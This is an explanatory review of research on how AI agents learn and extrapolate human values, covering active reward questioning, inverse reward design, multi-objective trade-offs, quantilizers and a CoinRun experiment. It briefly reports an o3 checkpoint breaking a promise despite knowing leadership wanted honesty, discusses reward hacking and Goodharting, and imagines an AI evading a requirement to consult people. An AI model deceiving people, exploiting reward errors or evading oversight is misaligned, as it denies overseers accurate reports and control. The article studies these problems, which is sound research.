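An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's finished reward as evidence about what she wants, not a definition of it. But it can learn from that reward only which training flight she likes best. The active version asks her to choose between two deliberately poor reward functions that both ignore stops. With one, the agent would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

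An agent can learn far more by asking Alice to compare second-best options than by repeatedly asking her for the best one. If she names the best of 100 reward functions, her answer gives at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, no matter how often she repeats it. A complete ranking gives up to log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, but she would have to make at least 525 comparisons to provide it.

To learn from an answer, the algorithm needs a model of how Alice chooses. It assumes that she picks reward function w from the set on offer with probability

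P(w | r\*) ∝ exp(β E[r\*(ξ)]),

where r\* is her true reward, ξ is the behaviour that w produces, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on a flight-buying task and a grid of hot and cold objects. In most tests the agent started with a million equally likely rewards. It asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured its performance in 100 new ones. Well-chosen questions led to much better performance than random questions or inverse reward design alone. Their advantage grew as the agent learned more, probably because a random question is unlikely to hit the little uncertainty that remains.

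One of their experiments shows the effect of leaving the true reward out of the prior. The true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features. An agent that considered rewards of this kind could infer it, even though its questions concerned only simple weighted sums of features. When the researchers restricted the agent's candidates to weighted sums, it became confident but did badly in the new environments. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that an agent has found the intended reward, since it may only have ruled out the other rewards it could consider.

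The method also can't learn the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If every flight on offer were in the daytime, Alice's choices wouldn't reveal how she feels about flying at night. Mindermann and colleagues suggested that the algorithm might choose the environments as well as the questions.

### Inventing situations to ask about

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses this idea in an algorithm that proposes new environments to a designer. The algorithm selects the environment in which the designer's choice of reward would reveal the most about the true reward. In CoinRun, it would favour a level with the coin somewhere other than the end, provided it could generate one.

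Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, invent behaviour instead of waiting for an agent to produce it. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of how the environment works. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how plausible the trajectory is under the generative model, λ is the weight on plausibility, and J(τ) is a measure of how useful it would be to ask about. ReQueST uses four versions of J. One looks for behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and another for behaviour unlike anything a person has labelled so far. The other two look for the highest and the lowest predicted rewards. Asking about the highest is a check for reward hacking, since a person can correct the reward model if the behaviour it scores best is in fact useless.

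The main test was a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal region. In training, it started in the lower left corner and rarely went near a trap in the upper right. In testing, it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap. Agents that had asked only about behaviour in the training environment never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent avoided them.

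The reward model had at first made much the same mistake as the CoinRun agent. The goal lay up and to the right of the starting position, and the model extrapolated that going past the goal in the same direction would be even better. ReQueST's search for high predicted rewards soon produced positions in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and later questions from this search clustered inside the goal.

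When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment, with no distribution shift, ReQueST did no better than simpler methods and sometimes did worse, because labels on real behaviour were more useful there. The best degree of realism varied by task. In the navigation task, the method depended on setting λ to zero, which put no weight on plausibility. In a car-racing game, it worked best when the generated behaviour had to be fully feasible, since people can find implausible footage hard to judge.

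A more basic limit is that ReQueST can ask only about things its generative model can produce. In another test, a system had to classify the handwritten digits 0 to 4, although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. ReQueST did well, but Reddy and colleagues had trained its generative model on unlabeled images of all ten digits, so it could generate an image of a 3 and ask for the label. Similarly, a system built in 1900 would have needed a model of the world that allowed for heart transplants to ask whether a patient with a transplanted heart was dead.

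### Choosing questions for language models

With language models, the choice is usually which two responses a person should compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to choose the responses, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Its two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which is nearly the opposite of seeking pairs that are hard to tell apart. The answer to such a comparison is fairly predictable, so it may reveal little about which of several rewards people have in mind, but it gives the language model a clear example to learn from.

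*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection at equal budgets, for a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. Active selection did not reliably do better. According to the paper, simple baselines can be competitive when a model has already learned a lot from pretraining and the available responses are varied and familiar. This agrees with Clarke's finding that random questions were informative enough on CartPole. Such benchmarks therefore hardly test the case that matters for value extrapolation, in which the informative comparison comes from a situation that the model rarely or never produces.

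Other work tries to improve the calculation of information gain, which requires samples from a probability distribution over reward models. Sampling takes a lot of computation for large networks, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) aims to make it practical. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of answers needed that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) uses information gain to choose between language models, by asking about prompts to which the models most likely to be best respond differently.

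Much as ReQueST searches for behaviour, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes training a generator to produce responses on which two reward models disagree and one gives a high score. If people judged those responses, their answers would correct errors that a language model might otherwise learn to exploit. But the generator could not expose an error that both reward models shared.

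### Unreliable teachers and undecided people

The value of a question also depends on who answers it. When two candidates are equally likely, an answer from someone who is wrong 5% of the time gives 0.71 bits of information, and one from someone who is wrong 20% of the time gives 0.28. An agent that knew both error rates could ask the second person two or three times as often, or ask only the first. An agent that wrongly assumed the second person was as reliable as the first would be 95% sure of conclusions that were right only 80% of the time.

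Mindermann and colleagues report a similar sensitivity. The algorithm wastes some of the information in people's answers if it underestimates their accuracy, and it can overfit to their mistakes if it overestimates their accuracy. In their experiments, the simulated person had exactly the accuracy that the algorithm assumed, but a developer would have to estimate each real person's accuracy.

Whether asking more questions helps also depends on the kind of error a teacher makes. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses several simulated teachers. One reverses 10% of its answers, another leaves out 10% of the comparisons, and a "myopic" one gives more weight to the end of each clip. Random reversals average out over many answers, but the myopic teacher's errors consistently favor the clip with the better ending, so asking again only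 makes the agent more confident in them. All the paper's experiments used disagreement to choose questions, because this had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection methods.

Christiano and colleagues compared people's answers with perfectly accurate simulated ones. On most of the Atari games, people's answers were about as useful as the simulated ones or slightly less so, and often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers suspected that the gap came from mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven flow of answers. In the driving game Enduro, however, human answers worked better than the true score. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent exploring at random seldom manages, while people gave credit for any progress towards it. An algorithm that treated every departure from the official reward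 as an error would have discarded this useful feedback.

People may also have no answer. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, and left the pairs people couldn't compare out of the training data. That makes sense for a confusing two-second clip, but in an unfamiliar situation, "I can't compare these" may be the most important response an agent could get, since it suggests that the concept has splintered for the person as well.

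Armstrong's historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The US Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had yet had to decide whether it allowed the president to prevent secession by force. Abraham Lincoln and the previous president extended the precedents in different ways. Asking more people what the Constitution meant would have produced many answers, but there was no settled view for them to report.

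An agent that assumes people always have a settled preference will misread answers from people who don't. It may treat a reply as almost a full bit of information about the reward when the reply depended on the wording of the question. It could check by asking again in different words. If the answers change, the agent has learned something about the person's uncertainty but little about the reward.

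### Does asking well require knowing what people value?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the paper on active inverse reward design, thinks a well-motivated AI could handle most of these difficulties by asking. Shah was replying to Armstrong, who had argued that learning to extrapolate human values is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. One of Armstrong's reasons was that even an instruction to avoid "large" or "dangerous" effects relies on human values to define those words. Shah agreed that a safe AI would need some knowledge of human values, and noted that the language model GPT-3 already had some. But Shah saw no need to build in all human values, including people's views on exotic philosophical cases.

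Shah thinks an AI should behave like a good personal assistant. Suppose an AI realises that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and that either would put the world in an unprecedented situation. It should describe the two options, give the person true and useful information about their consequences, and ask. If it can predict that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that doesn't settle it, the AI can pick at random or take an average. Shah expected most failures caused by not knowing all of human values to be unlikely, solvable by deferring to people, or unimportant.

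Armstrong replied that the argument depended mostly on the word "well-motivated". A hostile AI would look for ways around any requirement to consult people, and an AI that cared only about meeting the requirement might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback. These cases don't refute Shah's proposal, which concerns a system that wants to help, but they show that a rule about asking can't replace that motive. Knowing what people want doesn't provide the motive either. The late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise even though its reasoning had mentioned that the company's leadership wanted honesty.

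Armstrong's other argument was that even a helpful AI must already know a lot about people's values to decide when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vitally important if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. Information gain can't distinguish the two situations, because it ignores what is at stake. The value of asking can:

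V(q) = E_a[max_x E[R(x) | a]] − max_x E[R(x)] − c,

where x is an action and c is the cost of the question. The first term is what the agent can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, and the second is what it can expect if it acts now.

Suppose the robot gains 1 point by moving and loses 0.1 by asking a question. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is in the gap, and the person can see whether there is. The answer carries 0.011 bits of information whatever the object might be. If the object could only be a cardboard box, and crushing it would lose 10 points, asking improves the expected result by only about 0.01, so the robot should move without asking. If it could only be a cat, and crushing it would lose 10,000 points, the robot's best action without asking is to stay still. Asking then improves the expected result by almost 1, far more than the 0.1 lost by asking.

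The example supports Armstrong, since the 10 and the 10,000 are facts about human values that the robot needs before it can decide whether to ask. It also gives Shah some support, because with these numbers the robot should ask whenever the possible harm exceeds 100, so it needs only a rough idea of how much people care about cats. Rough estimates are good enough in familiar settings, but they are less reliable when the object in the gap is of a kind that nobody has thought about.

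Shah then asked why an AI would need people's extrapolated preferences at all, since a human, Alice, could help Bob without knowing what his values would become after long reflection. She could even help an alien. She would make mistakes, but they wouldn't be catastrophic unless the alien's values were very strange, such as holding that the worst possible thing is for anyone ever to say a particular word. Armstrong doubted this. Without a theory of the alien's mind, meaning an account of how its words and behaviour relate to what it wants, Alice would be projecting human assumptions onto it. Shah agreed that she should learn such a theory first and be very conservative until she had, but saw no reason why an intelligent Alice couldn't learn it.

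Armstrong answered with a story, *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, in which the roles are reversed. An alien named Alice studies humans and notices that they say different things in public than in private, and when emotional than when calm. In her own species, public and emotional statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same of humans. The evidence seems to support her assumption, since people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then obey them, which fits the praise better than the mockery.

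Correcting Alice is difficult. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because she considers calm private speech insincere. She may still politely agree, because she thinks that is the custom. If people instead make the same point in public and with emotion, their performance looks forced, and she concludes that statements of that kind are insincere too, so the true information makes her theory worse. Armstrong argues that Alice needs some correct assumptions about people before their answers can teach her anything, and that observation alone can't supply them.

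Her mistake has the same structure as the missing third reward, but her false assumption is about the teacher. If Alice gives no weight to the possibility that calm speech is sincere, she will explain away every calm correction. One reader of the story objected that an alien in her position should be hugely uncertain, which would keep her from acting on her theory. Armstrong answered that her predictions of human behaviour might be excellent, so her confidence could seem justified. Another reader suggested that she find a fact people had a motive to lie about and check whether their public or their private statements about it were true. A third objected that designers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad outcomes anyway, and that it should be able to learn from these which kind of speech to trust.

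An AI trained on human writing starts with much better assumptions than the alien about how people answer questions, because people constantly write about sincerity, flattery and tact. This makes gross errors like hers less likely, which supports Shah's view for ordinary questions. But the AI's assumptions may still be wrong when a case is new to the people answering as well as to the AI.

Armstrong and Shah agree that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values if it starts with enough correct assumptions to learn the rest, but they disagree about how many it needs. Armstrong also suggested combining the approaches, so that other ways of learning values would help an AI ask better questions, and the answers would improve what it had learned. A person may not be available to answer under either approach. If there is no time to ask, Shah would have the AI act on its best guess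 about what the person would prefer, and he assumes this won't happen often.

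## What should an agent do while several rewards remain possible?

An AI that can't reach a human in time could pick the most likely reward and ignore the others, but sometimes one action does fairly well under all the candidate rewards. The tools for finding such actions come mostly from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each policy has a separate score for each reward.

Armstrong's example is an agent trained to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only door and the only red object. In a new maze, the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. One candidate reward is for reaching doors, and another is for reaching red objects. Suppose going straight to one object scores 10 under the matching reward and 0 under the other. Visiting both takes longer, so it scores 6 under each. The last two columns show what happens if someone changes the scale or the zero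 point of one reward.

| Option | Door reward | Red reward | Average | Worst case | Average, door reward × 10 | Worst case, red reward + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Window | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores and equal probabilities, visiting both objects has the best average score and the best worst-case score. It has the best average only while the probability of the door reward is between 40% and 60%. At 61%, going straight to the door averages 6.1, so an agent that maximises the average ignores the window.

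### Choosing from a Pareto front

A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In the maze, "door", "window" and "both" are on the front, but "nothing" is not, because "both" does better under each reward.

To choose from the Pareto front, an agent needs a utility function, which turns a list of scores into one number. Linear scalarisation uses a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. An agent that maximises expected reward uses this sum, with the probability it assigns to each reward as the weight. A non-linear alternative is to use the worst case, min(R₁, R₂).

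Suppose the door and the window are further apart, so that visiting both scores only 4 under each reward. "Both" is still on the Pareto front, and maximising the worst-case score still selects it. Maximising a weighted sum never does, because either "door" or "window" scores at least 5 whatever the weights. As *gTLO* (2022) explains, this method, called linear scalarisation, finds only policies on convex parts of the front, where it bulges outwards.

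Now let the agent toss a coin between the door and the window. It expects 5 under each reward, which looks better than a certain 4. But on any one run it gets 10 under one reward and 0 under the other. Whether the coin toss is better depends on when the agent applies the utility function u to its total rewards G:

- after averaging, u(E[G]), the coin toss scores min(5, 5) = 5 and "both" scores 4;
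- before averaging, E[u(G)], the coin toss scores 0 and "both" scores 4.

Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the first is more common in reinforcement learning and the second in game theory. The two criteria always agree when the utility function is linear.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when to average outcomes before applying the utility function and when to apply the function first. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so it can average first. A patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how good that one outcome is likely to be, so the utility function has to be applied before averaging. An agent that meets a splintered reward in a single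 irreversible decision is more like the patient.

Some problems need more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers sharing three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, below the daily danger level of 25, but 525 units over a 30-day month, above the monthly danger level of 400. If the others take turns, they absorb about 28 or 56 units on their days, above the daily level. A schedule designed around only one of these limits would exceed the other.

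### Why the scale of a reward matters

An agent that maximizes the average of the possible rewards will choose "door" if the door reward is multiplied by ten, even though it has learned nothing new about what its designers want. The best policy under the door reward alone stays the same, so an expert who always takes the best action would behave the same way at either scale. The average therefore depends on a scale that the demonstrations can't determine.

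Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, expects this problem to be systematic. ("Goodharting" means pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal until it no longer tracks the goal.) An agent with many candidate rewards will put most of its effort into those that are easy to increase and not too unlikely. The intended reward may be hard to increase. For example, it may require people to lead flourishing lives, while a rival reward requires only a high value for a variable labelled "flourishing".

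Armstrong's remedy is to normalise the rewards, putting them all on a common scale. For example, the agent could rescale each reward so that doing nothing scores 0 and the best available policy scores 1. In the maze, "both" would then score 0.6 under each reward whatever the original scales, and an agent maximising the average would choose it again. Armstrong concedes that every standard method of normalisation introduces some distortion. With this one, if a choice risked a life under one candidate reward but only a scuffed floor under another, the agent would give the two equal weight.

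Planning for the worst case has a different weakness, because the result depends on where each reward has its zero. Adding 20 to every score under the red reward doesn't change which option has the best average, but it makes "door" the option with the best worst case, because the red reward is then never the lower of the two. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore needs to first subtract a reference point from each reward, such as that reward's score for doing nothing.

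### Language models with several rewards

Developers face some of the same problems when they train a language model on several rewards at once, such as correctness and brevity. GRPO, a popular training method, generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Developers usually add the rewards together first, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. If a group's two answers earn totals of 0 and 1, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into −0.71 and 0.71. The result is the same if the second answer satisfies both rewards and earns 2. *GDPO* preserves the difference by normalising each reward separately before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the others, and so reweights the rewards by their variance.

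Normalising didn't stop the easier reward from dominating. When Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens (word fragments), one model learned within about 100 training steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell at first. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half made little difference to how many answers were too long. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With the new method, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This is a good solution when designers know which reward has priority, but an agent choosing between "door" and "red" doesn't know that.

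Other researchers train one model to cover a whole Pareto front, so that users can choose the trade-off later. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt, for example asking the model to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary shifts the mix of weights towards those that the model currently serves worst:

max_θ min_α E[w · J(θ, w)], with w drawn from a distribution with parameters α,

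where J(θ, w) lists the model's expected rewards when the prompt contains the weights w. No fixed mix of weights worked well for both pairs of objectives they compared. The adversarial method gave the best front on most tasks and took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven weightings. It also kept its lead when different reward models scored the answers, whereas a rival method's performance collapsed, probably because it had fitted the particular reward models used in training.

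An agent could put its probabilities for the candidate rewards in such a prompt and update them as it learned more, without retraining. But the model still maximises a weighted sum, so it may miss a compromise like the (4, 4) option in the maze.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding conflicting rewards produces a compromise that serves each of them badly. They train one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to fail on any of them. When generating text, they combine the policies' logits for the next token:

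z = Σ_k α_k z_k⁺ − γ z⁻.

The negative term pushes the model away from answers that do badly on even one reward, which resembles planning for the worst case. On science questions, the method beat the best competing method by 17.8 points with one small model and by 0.6 points with another. It might not transfer well to the maze, because mixing a policy of walking to the door with a policy of walking to the window might not produce a plan to visit both.

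Reaching the front is also hard in practice. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that some existing approaches seldom find Pareto-optimal policies even when researchers know the front. In all these experiments, the developers chose the objectives and wanted all of them, whereas the agent in the maze has two readings of a single objective, one of which is probably wrong.

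### Reading a stated reward in context

Inverse reward design, the method to which Mindermann and colleagues added questions, directly addresses competing interpretations of a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava.

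In inverse reward design, Alice's reward is evidence about what she wants only in the environments she had in mind. Let φ(ξ) count the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and let a reward be a set of weights on those features. If w\* is the intended reward and M̃ the training environment, the probability that Alice writes down w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)]),

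where ξ is what a robot following w̃ would do in M̃, and β again measures how reliably she chooses. So she is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, whatever it would lead to elsewhere. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count that w̃ produces in training, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written.

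No training trajectory crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the lava weight drops out of both terms. If the robot initially gave equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 per square, it correctly keeps those probabilities after reading Alice's reward, from which it learns a lot about grass but nothing about lava.

Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. The three values average 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take any short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of rewards w₁, …, wₙ from the distribution and choose the trajectory that does best under the least favourable one:

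ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i · φ(ξ).

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at every step, so one sampled reward can supply the worst value for lava and another for grass. This version was much more robust in a preliminary comparison, because no single reward in the sample had to be the worst for every kind of terrain. The choice of reference point also matters. Setting the reward at the starting position to zero makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Comparing each plan with average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the robot could usually still find a route much like its training routes.

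The tests used gridworlds where training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, and about 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. The literal robot relied on one sensor and went to the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized, because Alice's reward could equally have been based on either sensor.

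In the hardest tests, the robots had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the stated reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward depended instead on a classifier's labels of dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem because the labels are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. It had to find a weighted sum of the numbers that matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Value extrapolation often starts from learned features like these labels, so the classifier result is probably more relevant to it.

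*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious robot as one that prefers actions whose rewards have low variance across the sampled reward functions. In gridworld tests, the cautious planner earned less reward than an ordinary one until both had identified the reward function, but its results varied less.

### How does an agent know when to be cautious?

Another cautious option is a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by the stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed it for problems where the stated goal omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, a goal that gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

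This limits the harm it can do. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that the stated goal ignores,

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ E_ordinary[c] / q.

If ordinary trading causes a crash one time in a million, the quantilizer with q at 1% causes a crash at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee doesn't require a list of candidate rewards, but it depends on how safe the ordinary distribution is, and even a small chance of harm can be too high if the harm is large enough.

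Armstrong objects that a quantilizer has no way to detect when it should be careful. Its q is the same in both mazes. In the original maze, the red door is plainly the goal, so choosing at random from good routes only wastes time. In the new maze, a quantilizer that ranks routes by the door reward may still ignore the window, because the top 1% of routes could all lead to the door. Armstrong makes the same objection to Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, whose caution depends on a parameter β. Cohen acknowledged that if β is high enough for people to be confident the agent is safe, the agent might always defer to its human mentor and so be useless.

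Armstrong would tie caution to splintering instead. The agent should become conservative when its reward has several natural extensions that disagree, and very conservative when they disagree a lot. One simple way to do this would be to score each action by

(1 − c) × average + c × worst case,

and let c rise from 0 to 1 with the disagreement D between the candidate rewards. In the original maze D is zero, so the agent heads for the door at full speed. In the maze where visiting both scores 4 under each reward, "door" scores 5(1 − c) and "both" scores 4, so the agent starts visiting both once c exceeds 0.2.

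I think this improves on a fixed setting, because the agent is cautious only where the reward is ambiguous. The agent would have to compute D for the outcomes of its plans as well as for its present situation, since its actions can lead to situations where its candidate rewards disagree. D also depends on how the agent normalises its rewards.

### When caution leads to inaction

The more candidate rewards an agent considers, the lower the worst-case score tends to be. If even one candidate scores every movement terribly, an agent that uses inaction as its reference point will do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would go round a giant pot of gold just as it goes round lava. They expect the agent will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions, which helps only if someone can answer.

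Averaging avoids this paralysis but can be one-sided. Armstrong imagines a robot in a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn in the right square. If the robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1%, its best policy is to stay in the left square forever. Armstrong argues that this is less unfair than it looks. Someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't know in advance which candidate would be judged more probable, would prefer this rule to having the robot walk back and forth, because walking uses up turns in the middle square, which earns nothing.

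According to Armstrong, we dislike this outcome because the example leaves out things we know about our values, such as their diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Suppose each further turn in a square is worth 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. Armstrong shows that, with a discount rate, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, however unlikely one of the rewards is.

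"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the robot gives the left reward a probability of 95%, and the first turn in the right square is worth 1, it has no reason to leave the left square until 0.95/(log n + 1) falls below 0.05, which takes about 66 million turns. The agent would switch sooner if returns diminished faster, but it would have to know how fast they diminish. One reader objected that this is hard to infer, and that the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate an average. In reply, Armstrong suggested normalising those as well.

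Shah objected more broadly that the analysis assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward. If it can, committing to the most likely or the average reward is almost always worse than learning more. Armstrong agreed. Designers could also give the agent some information at the start. If they tell it that they fear one-sided outcomes, it can infer that the intended reward probably has diminishing returns, or that its own calculations give that reward too little probability.

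None of this helps if the intended reward is not among the candidates. Suppose the red door in the training maze was also the way out, and the designers wanted the agent to leave. If the way out is now a gap in the wall, visiting both the door and the window earns nothing under the intended reward. A learning process that favours simple rewards is more likely to miss the intended one, which is usually more complicated than the alternatives. Armstrong considers this probably the most important problem to solve in the area. Inverse reward design also depends on having the intended reward among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their robot had described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would have matched what Alice wanted.

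### When candidates are opposed

Balancing works best when one action can serve several rewards. Armstrong adds a square to the robot's world that gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one. When the left reward has a probability of 50.1%, this square averages 0.60 a turn and the left square only 0.50, so the robot chooses the compromise. If the new square instead gives 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right one, it averages 0.70 a turn. The robot then goes there, even though this is worse than doing nothing under the right reward.

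Armstrong at first described the second case as negative-sum, but withdrew the term after a reader pointed out that its rewards add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the compromise. The important difference is the shape of the Pareto front. If it is rounded, a small error in the probabilities moves the agent to a slightly different compromise, but if it is flat, the same error can move the agent from one extreme to the other.

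Two rewards that merely compete for resources can still leave room for trade, as people with different aims do in an economy. Directly opposed rewards don't. Armstrong's example is an AI that may have been meant to keep people happy or to follow negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which could favour a world with nobody in it. In the extreme case, R₂ = −R₁. If the agent gives R₁ a probability p, its average reward is

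pR₁ − (1 − p)R₁ = (2p − 1)R₁.

If R₁ has a 51% probability and R₂ is its exact opposite, the expected reward is 0.02R₁, and the policy that maximises it also maximises R₁. Normalising the rewards changes the 0.02 but not the policy. Giving R₁ diminishing returns doesn't change the policy either, if R₂ remains its exact opposite. A cautious agent, which maximises the worst case of −|R₁|, does nothing if doing nothing scores zero, because −|R₁| is highest when R₁ is zero.

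Doing nothing can also cause harm. The police AI that finds a surgeon standing over a patient with a stopped heart can arrest the surgeon, which may kill the patient, or hold back, which under its old definition lets a killer go free. Either choice is a disaster under one of its candidate rewards, and no third option is acceptable under both. On AXRP, Armstrong said that the toy cases in which extrapolation can't succeed are mainly like this, where there are too many options and bad decisions do too much harm.

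## Has anyone combined these techniques in one agent, and did it work?

Stuart Armstrong has worked on two small experiments that each combined several of these techniques in one agent. In the first, an agent playing CoinRun produced two candidate rewards, asked a person once to choose between them, and trained further on the chosen reward. In the second, an agent in a game called Humans detected a probable error in its learned reward and corrected it without asking anyone. Both agents did much better than agents without these steps, but neither experiment covered the whole process of value extrapolation.

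### One question about a coin

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard CoinRun agent for 200 million time steps on levels with the coin at the far right. They trained a second agent on levels of the same kind, then let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each level, which gave it at most 2,500 observations. Each observation included two successive images, because a single image does not show the character's momentum.

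ACE, Aligned AI's diversification algorithm, compared these observations with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers tried two ways of using them. A "prudent" agent maximised their average, with no human help. For the other agent, a person chose between two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly. After the person picked the coin, this agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the learned coin reward instead of the real one.

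The table shows how often each agent got the coin in levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Coins collected | Points above always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent, no human answer | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The first agent chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, so it got coins only by accident. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, so it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin.

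The prudent agent beat the standard one by 6.29 points, and the agent that also received the human answer scored another 6.28 points higher. So about half of the total improvement required no feedback.

The second half is not purely the value of knowing the right reward, because pursuing both rewards is also more dangerous. To earn both, the agent has to go to the end before taking the coin, which ends the level. Suppose it has reached the coin safely, and would survive the stretch between the coin and the end with probability b in each direction. Taking the coin at once earns an average reward of ½. Going to the end first earns

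½b + ½b²,

which is higher whenever b is above about 0.62. If b is 0.9, the longer route earns 0.855 on average, so a prudent agent should take it. But it will then get the coin only 81% of the time, while an agent that knows the coin is the goal will get it every time.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the final result as more than a four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They are comparing margins over a policy of always going right, which the ACE agent beat by 16.20 points and the standard agent by 3.63. In total, the ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent, and it still missed 28% of the coins.

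The misses might come from errors in the learned reward or from a lack of skill, since the original training never required the agent to turn back and the extra training was only 0.05% as long. Training another agent on the true reward for the same 100,000 steps would have helped to separate these explanations.

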